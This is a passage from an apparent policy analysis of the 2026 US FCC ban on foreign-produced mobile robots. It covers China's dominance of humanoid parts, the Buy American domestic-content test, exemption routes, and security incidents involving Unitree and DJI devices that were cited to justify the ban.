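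By contrast, Smart Analytics Global attributed more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). The two counts may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for parties and shows. AgiBot's small X2 model is popular in that rental market, and more than 300 of the company's robots perform and lead tours at a theme park in southern China.

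Unitree's filings support the more cautious reading. According to Josef Chen, they show that research and education provided three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, while factories and other industrial work provided less than 5%. At least half of what the company classes as "industry" was robots that give guided tours of businesses.

The state is also a major customer. Morgan Stanley told the Associated Press that China's 2025 orders were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), and that many came from state-owned companies that wanted humanoids for power plants, data centers or entertainment. Such orders keep production lines busy and may speed up learning, but they are weak evidence that a robot earns back its price. Chan also found signs that capacity exceeded demand. Matrix Robotics in Shanghai said it could deliver 5,000 humanoids in 2026 but had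 orders for roughly 1,000.

### How long a non-Chinese supply chain would take

Semafor's claim that it could take years to build a supply chain without Chinese parts is convincing for cheap robots made in large numbers. It is less convincing for small batches of expensive robots, because companies outside China already make every type of part in the table. A tenth of the world's magnet-making capacity is outside China, which should be plenty for a few hundred humanoids, although carmakers and other buyers compete for it.

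American companies have announced factories much bigger than their current sales:

- Tesla planned to start its first Optimus production line before the end of 2026 and eventually make a million robots a year, according to Sacra's *Tesla Scale Threat to Humanoids*.
- Agility's factory could produce more than 10,000 robots a year at its peak, and Apptronik is designing Apollo around suppliers in Texas and Mexico, with a target of less than $50,000 for parts, according to Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus*. The contract manufacturer Jabil will build Apollo.
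- Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to make 30,000 Atlas robots a year, according to Live in the Future's *Every Humanoid Robot Maker Announced a Factory. Nobody Announced Enough Actuators*. Atlas is due to cost about $130,000.

These plans are mostly for assembling robots, not for making their parts. Sun reported in *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* (2025) that Tesla and Figure relied heavily on Chinese suppliers for actuators, joints and ball screws. Counterpoint says Tesla's main suppliers are now adding capacity in China and overseas. Tesla may therefore make robots in high volumes well before it can do without China.

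Live in the Future, a little-known site, estimates that companies would need more than 7 million precision actuators a year by 2028 to meet their combined announced targets, compared with a known capacity of under 2 million. Those targets are far above present demand. At 28 actuators per robot, 7 million would be enough for 250,000 humanoids, about five times Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments this year.

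Actuators may be faster to replace than some other parts. McKinsey describes a large automotive supplier that went from no involvement in humanoids to a key role in actuators in less than two years. Bosch has agreed to supply components and produce motors with the German humanoid maker Neura Robotics, and the Canadian parts maker Magna has invested in Sanctuary AI. But some Western suppliers also work with Chinese robot makers. The automotive supplier's three customers include Leju, and Bosch's investment arm has a joint venture with Galbot. German or Japanese parts also wouldn't count as American under the ban's domestic-content test.

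Magnet production will probably take longest to build up outside China. China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus production after Beijing tightened export licensing. Morgan Stanley estimates that new rare-earth facilities can take up to 20 years to develop, according to Wccftech. Motors without rare earths would avoid the problem, but Patsnap, a patent-data company, finds that two Chinese companies, Gree and Midea, and South Korea's LG hold most of the relevant patents.

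Josef Chen is more optimistic about the West because high wages give it a stronger reason to automate. Halving labor costs saves Unitree 4% when labor is 8% of total costs, but it would save an American factory 20% if labor were 40%. Unitree expects its new motor line to cut the cost of one robot model by less than 2%, so it has little reason to automate quickly. But an automated line pays off only if the design stays the same for long enough. McKinsey says that large-scale production needs predictable orders over several years, stable designs and common standards, and that the industry doesn't fully have any of these yet.

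## What did the US ban on 28 July 2026?

Since 28 July 2026, a company that wants to sell a new model of mobile robot in the United States has generally had to either make it there, mostly from American parts, or get an exemption from the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. The rule does not single out China or require robots to be free of Chinese parts. These details heavily affect how many robot bodies American developers lose access to.

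### From the statute to the ban

The ban is based on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which Congress passed to keep risky equipment out of American communications networks. The Act requires the FCC to maintain the Covered List, but national security officials judge the risk. According to the fact sheet the FCC (2026) released with the ban, the agency can change the list only at those officials' direction.

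The officials made that judgment in the National Security Determination of 27 July. They found that foreign-produced robots create a supply-chain weakness and a cybersecurity risk, and cited several security incidents as evidence. Wiley, a law firm, calls the group behind the determination "unnamed" in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The FCC concluded that the finding was a "specific determination" of unacceptable risk under the Act, which obliged it to list the robots. On that reading, the agency could not consider the effect on prices or research.

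The listing works as a ban because, under a separate FCC rule, nothing on the Covered List can get the authorization that a new model needs to enter the market. Every applicant must also certify that its device is not on the list, so a robot maker has to determine before applying whether its product legally counts as foreign, and it is responsible for that determination. Violators risk fines and seizure of their goods, and the FCC can refer willful cases for criminal prosecution, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

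For most of its history, the Covered List named companies, starting in 2021 with Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. The robot entry identifies equipment by where it was produced rather than by company, so Unitree and a German manufacturer face the same restriction.

### Which robots does it cover?

The FCC adopted the determination's definition of an "advanced robotic device". As the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets it out, a mobile machine falls under the definition if it meets all four of these conditions:

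- It is capable of locomotion, navigation, obstacle avoidance or movement on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a component that can provide a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, navigation or data collection, or lets someone command it remotely.

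Humanoids and quadrupeds easily meet these conditions. The definition covers them whether a neural network or a person with a remote control chooses their movements. A humanoid without a network connection would fall outside the definition, but it could not use a planning model like Google's ER 2, which requires sending video to a data center.

A robot vacuum also meets the definition because it drives itself around the floor, usually weighs more than 4.4 pounds with its dock, senses furniture, and connects to Wi-Fi at far more than 200 kilobits per second. The FCC has confirmed that the ban covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the definition, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

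Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that the government may have included vacuums by accident. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, argues that consumer devices were intended targets, since the determination relies partly on a flaw that exposed camera feeds from household robots. Sidley's reading is more convincing, because officials who used household robots as evidence are unlikely to have forgotten them when they wrote the definition.

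The definition excludes connected vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. It also excludes fixed robots, such as industrial arms bolted to a factory floor. It was initially unclear whether the ban covered automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses along set paths. On 20 August, the FCC said that they may fall under it.

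The exclusion of fixed robots matters for software research because most of the comparisons between Chinese and American models used arms that stand in place, such as the Franka and the SO-101. A laboratory can probably still import a newly released fixed arm from a Chinese maker. The ban applies if the maker puts the same arms on a motorized base, as Galbot does with its wheeled robots. Morrison Foerster warns of borderline cases, such as a nominally fixed robot that its owner can reposition.

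The ban also doesn't cover parts sold separately. Sidley gives actuators and batteries as examples, and hands should also fall outside the ban because they can't move along the ground by themselves. Apptronik could then keep fitting new hands from Singapore or Beijing to its humanoid, although their cost would count against the robot in the test of origin.

The ban covers foreign robot hardware but not foreign software, a distinction Semafor describes as one between bodies and brains. The definition mentions AI model weights only as something a covered robot contains, and Sidley points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. An American-made humanoid could therefore run Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0, whereas a new Unitree model could not enter the market even if it ran Google's software.

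### What makes a robot "foreign-produced"?

A robot is foreign-produced if it fails to qualify as a domestic end product, a category from the rules for government purchasing under the Buy American Act. Sidley says this is the first time a Covered List entry has depended on a standard from trade law. The test, in section 25.101(a) of title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has two conditions. The manufacturer must make the robot in the United States, and

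cost of domestic components / cost of all components > 65%

The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029. Some law firms' summaries give 70% for that year, but Sidley and Crowell & Moring give 75% and cite the regulation.

A humanoid with $40,000 of components passes the test only if more than $26,000 worth are American. From 2029, more than $30,000 worth must be. The table shows how the test applies to four hypothetical robots.

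| Where it is made | American parts | Chinese parts | Japanese and German parts | Domestic share | Result before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0 | 25% | Foreign |
| US | $22,000 | $0 | $18,000 | 55% | Foreign |
| US | $27,000 | $13,000 | $0 | 67.5% | Domestic |
| China | $31,000 | $9,000 | $0 | 77.5% | Foreign |

The first robot is the kind Semafor described, an American machine built mostly from Chinese parts. The second has no Chinese parts but still fails the test, because components from allies count as foreign. The Department of War's purchasing rules give credit for parts from treaty partners, but the determination did not use that version of the test.

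The third robot passes with $13,000 of Chinese parts, though it would fail in 2029. Its maker could be Chinese, since ownership isn't part of the test. If Unitree opened a factory in Texas and bought enough American components, its robots would count as domestic. A robot that an American company designed in California and built in Shenzhen would be treated like the fourth robot.

Actuators are the largest obstacle to compliance. Foreign parts must stay below 35%, and McKinsey put actuators at 40–60% of a typical humanoid's parts bill. A typical humanoid whose actuators all came from abroad would therefore exceed the limit even if every other part were American.

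Companies may be able to get around this by manufacturing components in the US from Chinese parts. The purchasing regulations define a component as something that goes directly into the finished product, and the origin of the component's own parts generally doesn't matter. If a company manufactured actuators in Ohio from Chinese magnets and gears, the whole cost of each actuator could count as American. However, companies and agencies often dispute how much work counts as manufacturing, and putting a Chinese actuator into a new housing probably wouldn't qualify.

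The test also measures parts by cost, which helps makers that buy expensive American ones. Suppose American parts cost 2.8 times as much as Chinese ones, in line with Morgan Stanley's estimates, and a company replaces a fraction *f* of an all-Chinese parts bill with them. The domestic share becomes

2.8f / (2.8f + 1 − f)

This passes 65% when *f* is about 0.40, and 75% when *f* is about 0.52. Replacing 40% of the parts by cost would raise Morgan Stanley's figure of $46,000 for a humanoid with Chinese parts to about $79,000, compared with nearly $130,000 for a robot with no Chinese parts. The calculation is rough, because the premium will differ from part to part and some American parts may not exist. But meeting the legal requirement is clearly easier than building the Chinese-free supply chain that Semafor described, let alone a fully American one.

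### Does the off-the-shelf waiver apply?

The regulation waives the 65% condition for commercially available off-the-shelf items, meaning goods sold in substantial quantities on the open market. Morrison Foerster says this waiver also applies to the robot ban. If so, a company could assemble a popular humanoid in Texas entirely from Chinese parts and sell it as a domestic product, which would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

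The argument for that reading is that the determination takes its definition from a passage of the regulation that also contains the waiver. But the waiver was written for government purchases, and an FCC authorization is not a purchase. A new model also can't have sold in substantial quantities in the United States before it is authorized, though it might have abroad. Sidley and Crowell & Moring both describe the 65% condition without mentioning the waiver, and the FCC's notice does not discuss it.

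The waiver probably doesn't apply. A robot maker that assumed it did would be taking a serious risk, because it would have to certify to the FCC that its robot was not foreign-produced.

### What stays legal?

According to the FCC's fact sheet, the ban does not stop sales of models the agency had already authorized, and people and companies can keep using robots they already have. Federal agencies can also still buy and use foreign robots, although bills in Congress would restrict this.

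The ban exempts the government because the FCC's authorization rules generally don't apply to equipment for federal use. Companies can also import limited numbers of unauthorized devices for research and testing, though the FCC has proposed to cut this allowance.

An authorization covers a whole model, so Unitree can build more robots of an approved model next year and ship them to American customers. Sidley notes that a robot without an authorization is not exempt just because it was already in an American warehouse on 28 July. Buyers can check a model's status by its FCC identification number.

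This protection may not be permanent. The law firm Pillsbury points to a separate FCC proposal to stop further imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that the agency had already approved. Nobody has announced a similar plan for robots, but a laboratory that expects to buy an already approved Chinese humanoid in 2030 is relying on the FCC not to adopt one.

### Updating an authorized robot

The FCC nearly made existing robots impossible to maintain. Manufacturers can normally make certain alterations, called permissive changes, to an authorized device without applying for a new authorization. Class I changes don't worsen the characteristics that the manufacturer reported to the FCC, and they generally need no filing. For Class II changes, the manufacturer must submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before selling the altered version.

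In October 2025, the FCC excluded equipment on the Covered List from both procedures. When the FCC added robots to the list nine months later, the exclusion applied even to models it had already authorized. Without further action, the makers of those models could not have issued security patches for them.

The FCC suspended the exclusion for software the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include updates that fix vulnerabilities, keep a robot working or make it compatible with a new operating system. It is less clear whether the waiver would cover an update meant mainly to teach an old robot new skills.

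A manufacturer that wants to change a hardware part covered by the permissive-change rules, perhaps because a supplier has stopped making a radio chip, needs a separate waiver. Morrison Foerster therefore sees the main risk in product updates, not in current stock. This is a particular problem for humanoids because their designs change so quickly. Improvements like Unitree's redesign of the G1's overheating motors make last year's robot much less attractive, and some could require FCC approval that the company can no longer get.

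### Conditional Approval

A foreign robot can also avoid the ban through a Conditional Approval, which removes a device or class of devices from the Covered List. For robots, only the Department of War can grant one. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028, and Sidley says this route closes after that date. A foreign startup releasing its first humanoid in 2029 would have to manufacture it in the United States unless the government changed the rules.

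A company applying for approval has to disclose its owners, list the robot's components and their sources, and say where the design and onboard software come from. It must also present a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new jobs, factory space and investment. One of its officers has to certify the application, and the company must then report on its progress every quarter. If the company breaks the terms, the department can end the approval and bar it from applying again. The department's decisions are final.

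According to Morrison Foerster, the department considers whether the robot itself is a security risk, whether it makes the supply chain more vulnerable, and whether the applicant is committed to American manufacturing. A promise to build a factory in the US doesn't make a foreign-made robot harder to hack, so the last criterion has more to do with industrial policy than with the security of the device. Sidley reads the process the same way, describing the production plans as commitments about investment and employment made to a national security agency.

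A Chinese humanoid maker has little chance of approval. Morrison Foerster considers an application "highly unlikely" to succeed if the company's supply chain relies significantly on China, even if the company promises to invest in the United States. Most companies that have received approvals for other products are American or from allied countries. The process could therefore soften the ban for European or Japanese humanoid makers, but many would first have to replace some Chinese suppliers.

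### What happened with drones and routers

The government had banned other products by place of production before it banned robots. The FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign consumer routers in March 2026. The table compares the three entries, using Sidley's analysis and a later notice from the FCC (2026).

| | Drones | Routers | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of listing | 22 December 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
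| Meaning of "foreign" | Undefined at first | Any major stage of production abroad, including design | Not a domestic end product |
| Who can grant exemptions | Department of War or Homeland Security | Department of War or Homeland Security | Department of War |
| How long an approval lasts | Indefinitely, with conditions | About 18 months | No term stated |
| First approvals | March 2026 | April 2026 | None announced by early December 2026 |

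The robot rule is in some ways milder than the rules for routers and drones. A robot designed abroad can still count as domestic, whereas a router designed abroad counts as foreign even if it is built in the US. Robot makers can also keep importing parts, while the drone rule bans eight categories of components. Domestic robots are permanently outside the ban, but the equivalent exception for drones expires at the start of 2028.

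The robot rule is stricter in other ways. The Department of War keeps a list of vetted drones that are exempt from the drone ban until 2028, but there is no such list for ground robots. The department also has sole control over exemptions.

The government changed the drone ban repeatedly after it began. Within about two weeks, the government had exempted the vetted drones and those that qualified as domestic end products. It exempted toy drones in June and extended the earlier exemptions by a year in July. It added power inverters to the list on the same day as robots and narrowed their definition three weeks later. The robot definition had not changed by late August, but these changes suggest that the government could still narrow it, for instance by exempting robot vacuums below a certain size.

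Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the US fell by 60–70% from a year earlier after the listing of DJI, the largest Chinese maker. A similar fall in robot imports would support Semafor's prediction of fewer robot bodies. However, other trade measures may have contributed to the drop in drone exports, and customers may have stocked up on DJI models beforehand.

The robot ban applies to every foreign country and took effect immediately. Its definition of a robot borrows from the Commerce Department's narrower rule on connected cars, which applies only to technology with links to China or Russia. That rule gives carmakers until model year 2027 to replace the software and until 2030 to replace the hardware.

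### How the government has applied the ban so far

The most notable decision since July came on 22 October, when the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver for foreign-made robotic devices, saying it wanted to prevent disruption to semiconductor manufacturing for Intel's customers (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* describes the devices as factory robots. They are presumably mobile, since the ban excludes fixed ones.

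Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* explains that the waiver allows hardware modifications to a robot that the FCC had authorized before the ban, and that it is the first waiver of its kind for robotics. It does not approve a new model, although some headlines made it sound like permission to import banned robots.

The FCC had done something very similar for routers in May. AT&T asked it to let suppliers make two types of hardware change to AT&T's routers, and the FCC (2026) partly granted the request for one year, to avoid disrupting customers' broadband. Both cases suggest that the agency will help a large customer keep essential equipment running. A university laboratory that wants better motors in its Chinese humanoids would have a weaker argument, because few people outside the laboratory would notice if it didn't get them.

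Wiley expects the FCC to keep considering such requests while it works on permanent rules for older models of listed equipment.

A new restriction on chips could also affect robots. Since 13 October, the FCC has refused to authorize some devices that contain processing or other logic components from companies named on the Covered List. That month, it used the rule to block two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The rule does not ban all Chinese chips, but it applies wherever the device was made, so a robot that passes the domestic-content test could still be refused authorization because of a single chip.

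No Conditional Approval for a ground robot appears to have been announced by early December, more than 18 weeks after the listing. The first drone approvals took about 12 weeks and the first router approvals about three. The slower pace might mean that the department is being stricter with robots, that few companies have applied, or that applicants need time to write their production plans.

On 21 August, the FCC announced that the Department of War had approved the Guard Dori USA v1 from Ascento, a Swiss company best known for wheeled security robots. But the notice classifies the device as an uncrewed aircraft system, and McNabb could not establish whether it was related to the company's ground robots (*FCC Grants Conditional Approval for Ascento UAS*, 2026).

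## How strong is the security case for the ban?

The National Security Determination behind the ban argues that someone could spy through a connected robot or take control of it, and that a country that depends on foreign robots is vulnerable if the supply stops. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Chinese robots, which is good public evidence for the first argument, but this mainly supports stricter security for all robots. A ban based on where robots are made depends much more on the second argument, which is largely about a future in which robots do important work.

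### The two arguments

In the passages the FCC quotes, the determination says a hostile actor could use networked robots to watch Americans or help foreign intelligence services, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026), a think tank's defense of the ban, argues that this is worse than a hacked phone or camera because robots constantly sense their surroundings, take commands over a network, and can move. A hacked humanoid could film a factory, as a hacked camera could, but it could also walk over to a machine and switch it off.

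If American warehouses came to rely on foreign robots, a foreign government could cut off new machines and spare parts during a conflict. This argument for the ban would apply even if nobody could hack the robots.

The two arguments overlap on software updates. ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) quotes officials warning that American users have "limited visibility" into how foreign makers develop their software. A maker could leave flaws unfixed, withhold updates, or make the robot work less well. A hospital's robots could then become unsafe without anyone hacking them.

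It is hard to know how much evidence the officials had. The FCC has not disclosed which agencies took part, and an official referred reporters who asked about the assessments to the published determinations, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters*. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the government has not publicly alleged that anyone is using today's robot vacuums for espionage or sabotage, as Vacuum Wars' *Why Is the U.S. Restricting New Foreign Robot Vacuums?* notes.

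### The three incidents

The determination cites three security failures, which K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarizes. Two involved Unitree's robots and one involved a vacuum from DJI, the Chinese drone maker.

The determination dates the first to an April 2025 report, but the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had published their findings in March. They discovered that Unitree had installed an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1, one of its quadrupeds. The service started whenever the robot was turned on, according to the disclosure record, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). It gave Unitree, or anyone else with a valid access key, complete control of the robot and a way into the owner's network. The record doesn't give the number of affected robots, but CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered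 in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions of the Go1 had the service, including one for research institutions.

Unitree canceled the known key two days after the researchers went public. However, the service stayed on the robots and would work again if the company issued a new key, so AHA! advised owners to disable it. The researchers had told Unitree on Twitter about their suspicions in December 2023, more than 15 months earlier.

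Makris and Finisterre also found the second flaw, which affected the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could take over the robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots nearby. This flaw is the basis for the determination's warning about a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots that grows by itself. The researchers did not build one, and the demonstration they published only made a robot restart.

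Unitree handled the researchers' report of the flaw badly. They contacted the company in May 2025, it stopped replying in July, and they went public on 20 September with the flaw still in the robots' software. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". IEEE Spectrum doesn't say how many robots are affected, but the affected models include the G1, the most widely used humanoid in research.

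The third incident began when Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. A post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) puts the number above 10,000. He could watch and listen through the robots and see floor plans of their owners' homes. K&L Gates says at one point that these were American homes, but TechSpot reports that the Romo was not on sale in the United States.

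DJI fixed the main flaw in early February 2026, without owners having to do anything. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the problem itself in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Azdoufal then found more weaknesses. According to *DJI rewards a researcher with $30,000 for Romo vulnerability discoveries*, by late February DJI had fixed one that let people see a robot's video without its PIN, and was upgrading the whole system to fix a more serious one.

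### Spying or carelessness?

The Bluetooth and Romo flaws were more likely the result of carelessness than of espionage. Strangers could exploit them as easily as Chinese intelligence could, and a spy agency would presumably want access that no one else could use. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, Schneier (2026) treated the Romo case as another example of how insecure internet-connected devices generally are.

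The Go1 service is more suspicious because Unitree installed it without telling customers. But it was a commercial product for managing equipment remotely, so Unitree may have wanted it for technical support. Neither the disclosure record nor the determination's summary of the incident shows that the company used it to spy.

A separate finding is closer to what the government fears. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, found that Unitree robots were sending data to servers in China without disclosure. He told IEEE Spectrum that the data could include sound, images and maps. Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* describes the transfer as continuous. This doesn't prove espionage either, since many companies collect data from their products, but Beijing could obtain the data whatever Unitree's reason for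 collecting it.

Makris considered both explanations equally bad. The maker's motives make little difference to a police force whose robot a stranger has taken over, but they matter more for policy. The government can require better engineering if the problem is carelessness. But if the worry is that Beijing could give a company orders in a crisis, even a well-engineered Chinese robot is a risk, because Chinese law obliges companies to help with state intelligence work. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain a ban on robots from Germany or South Korea.

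The incidents also can't show that Chinese robots are less secure than American ones. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. If outsiders can't buy a company's humanoids, fewer of their flaws will be published, whether or not the software is better. The Verge's *The ban on robot vacuums won’t make them safer, only worse* lists two American brands, iRobot and Shark, among the vacuum companies that have had security flaws or data breaches.

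### Would a security standard work better?

All three incidents involved software or servers, but the ban depends on where a company makes the hardware. An American-made G1 could pass the domestic-content test and still run the same software. Adam Chan, the FCC's national security counsel, confirmed in ChinaTalk's *FCC’s Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026) that the FCC's action would not stop Unitree from opening an American factory. Chan added that the government has other tools for reviewing risky foreign investments.

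A security standard would deal with the incidents more directly than a ban. An inspector who listed every program that starts with the robot would probably have noticed the Go1's hidden service, and a test of the Wi-Fi set-up could have caught the Bluetooth flaw. The tests would have had to include DJI's servers to prevent the Romo incident. The standard could also set a deadline for manufacturers to answer researchers, which would have made it harder for Unitree to ignore them for months.

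Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, supports the FCC's direction but wants the agency to assess the devices too. In IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*, he calls security "a property of engineering, not geography". He recommends combining the FCC's proposed lists of hardware and software components with the requirements of the Cyber Trust Mark, an American security label for smart-home devices. Finite State analyzes the software in connected products, so it could benefit from such a rule.

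The label's future is in doubt, partly because of the FCC. *The FCC has probably killed a plan to improve smart home security* (Bonifield, 2025) reports that the program's lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, a few months after the FCC began investigating the program over ties to China. Even if the label survives, it will be voluntary.

The Conditional Approval process could also have tested security, but the application has "not one question about encryption, or authentication", according to Justin Stewart, a privacy and security specialist quoted in Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*. The Department of War's reviewers would have to get most of their technical evidence elsewhere.

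The router ban is a discouraging precedent. The Verge's *The US government just banned Roombas* notes that the government quickly exempted Netgear, although hackers had targeted its routers in Volt Typhoon, one of the hacking campaigns used to justify that ban. Sean Hollister, who wrote the article, also wrote the Romo report that the determination cites, and he thinks the government drew the wrong conclusion from it.

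Supporters of the ban can point to the limits of inspection. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told IMPO that inspectors can examine software but can't fully check hardware from a factory they don't control. Someone could put a modified chip in a single robot, so finding one robot clean doesn't show that the next one is safe. This is a real weakness of testing, though none of the three incidents involved tampered hardware. The ban also only partly reduces the risk, because a domestic robot can still contain some foreign parts, and a malicious chip might cost a few dollars.

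Software updates create another problem for a standard, because a robot could pass every test and then receive an update that changes how it behaves. Regulators could require outside checks of updates, but they couldn't easily force a Chinese company to keep supplying updates during a war. Mehul Nariyawala, whose company Matic assembles robot vacuums in California, told The Verge that domestic manufacturing makes it easier to rule out hidden hardware access and to hold companies accountable. Matic stands to gain from the ban, but he is right that an American maker is easier to hold to its obligations.

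Rules on where companies store data would do less. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that these rules address only spying, not remote control, and work only if the robot has no hidden connection to its maker. The Romo case supports this. According to TechSpot, DJI says it keeps the data on US servers, yet Azdoufal reached the system from Spain.

### Why ban robots from every country?

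Adam Chan gives the clearest explanation of why the rule is so broad. He says naming individual companies would lead to "whack-a-mole", as makers changed their names or sold through others. There is some evidence for this from drones, where Chan says one company apparently lied to the FCC about manufacturing in the United States and the agency is pursuing others that may be relabeling banned equipment. A ban on Chinese robots alone would give companies a reason to disguise where their robots came from. But companies can also evade a place-of-production rule by lying, as one apparently did with drones, and the government accepted the risk that companies would disguise where products came from when it limited its connected-car rule to China and Russia.

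Chan also told ChinaTalk that the executive branch does not want to grant broad exemptions to companies that keep producing abroad, even if their ownership and cybersecurity raise no major concerns. A secure Swiss robot could therefore be denied an exemption because its maker won't move production. The risk of hacking can't justify the ban in such a case, so the argument for banning robots from allies depends almost entirely on the concern about dependence. Chan accepts that industrial policy is part of the ban's purpose, but calls the choice between industrial policy and national security "a false dichotomy" because a country that needs robots in wartime has to be able to make them.

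Dependence on China is a fair reason for the ban, because China could stop exports in a conflict with the United States. The case for including allies is weaker, since their factories would make the US less dependent on China. The ban also leaves some of that dependence in place, because American actuators can contain Chinese magnets.

### Approved models and federal purchases

The ban does not reduce the known risks from existing robots. Unitree can keep selling the G1 in the United States, even though it was one of the models with the Bluetooth flaw, but would need an exemption to sell a better-protected successor. Seemant Sehgal, the head of the security company BreachLock, told ClearanceJobs that without a plan for existing devices, the ban is "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure". He said these devices have the same remote access and depend on the same kinds of updates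 as the banned ones.

The exception exists mainly because the Covered List normally blocks only new authorizations. Adam Chan presents this as an advantage because it gives businesses several years to adapt, and because robots improve so quickly that few of today's models will still be on the market in five years. His reasoning makes more sense if the danger is future dependence than if the danger is that someone could take over a robot tomorrow.

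Approved robots can receive security updates until 2029, which reduces the immediate risk. Stacey Higginbotham, a policy fellow, told Consumer Reports that owners might stop receiving updates after that. The ban could then leave old robots less secure, unless the government extends the deadline as it did for routers.

The exception for federal agencies follows from the limits of the FCC's authority, which is why it applies even on military bases, where a hijacked robot would do more harm than in a living room. It doesn't show that officials consider the robots safe, and it doesn't cover local police.

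### The value of acting early

Supporters compare robots with telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the US had to remove from its networks after carriers came to depend on it. Adam Chan argues that dependence is cheapest to fix before the industry grows. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, makes the same case in the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of statements praising the ban.

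The potential savings are large. At Unitree's average price of about $25,000, replacing 5,000 humanoids with others at the same price would cost $125 million, and replacing a million would cost $25 billion, not counting disruption to their owners. Chan adds that nobody has to be sure humanoids will succeed, because the ban on them will matter little if they fail and will have been worthwhile if they become essential.

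This is the best argument for covering humanoids now, but it assumes that the ban does little damage in the meantime, including to American research. It doesn't apply to robot vacuums, because Americans already own millions of them. The early years are also the cheapest time to introduce a security standard, since manufacturers could design their robots to meet it before building factories and selling large fleets.

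## What does the ban do to American robotics?

The ban has done little visible damage so far, mainly because American laboratories can still buy the Chinese robots they use most. If Semafor is right about a shortage of robot bodies, the shortage will come later, as those models age and their successors can't enter the market. How bad it gets depends on whether American companies can offer something comparable by then, and on how many new foreign robots the FCC lets researchers import despite the ban.

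### How much do researchers rely on Chinese robots?

The best figures come from RoboStore, a New York company that became Unitree's main distributor in North America. Its founder, Teddy Haggerty, said it had sold more than 1,500 robots and worked with over 150 universities, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Its customers include Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia. The Robot Report's *RoboStore launches Robo Inc. to help U.S. organizations deploy robots* (2026) says it has more than 4,000 American customers, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 robots unless many of them rented a robot or bought something else. The figure of 1,500 robots, which includes quadrupeds, is safer to use.

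*Part IV*, a chapter of an online survey of humanoids, describes Unitree's H1 as the default research humanoid in China and abroad through 2024 and 2025. It names only a few of the papers that used it, and nobody seems to have counted them all. RobotLAB, an American reseller, lists university laboratories and AI research groups first among the typical buyers of Unitree's smaller G1.

Even Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the ban, writes that American researchers and startups "overwhelmingly rely" on Unitree because it sells the only humanoids that outsiders can freely program. Semafor was therefore right that many Americans train and test their software on Chinese machines, though there is no precise count.

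Besides price, SemiAnalysis attributes Unitree's appeal to its detailed development kit and a large community of researchers who share their code. In March 2026, Hugging Face added full support for the G1 to LeRobot, its open-source software for training robots, according to Sacra's *Unitree as Default Research Chassis*. A laboratory that switched to another robot would lose some of this shared work and probably have to collect new training data.

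### What would an American replacement cost?

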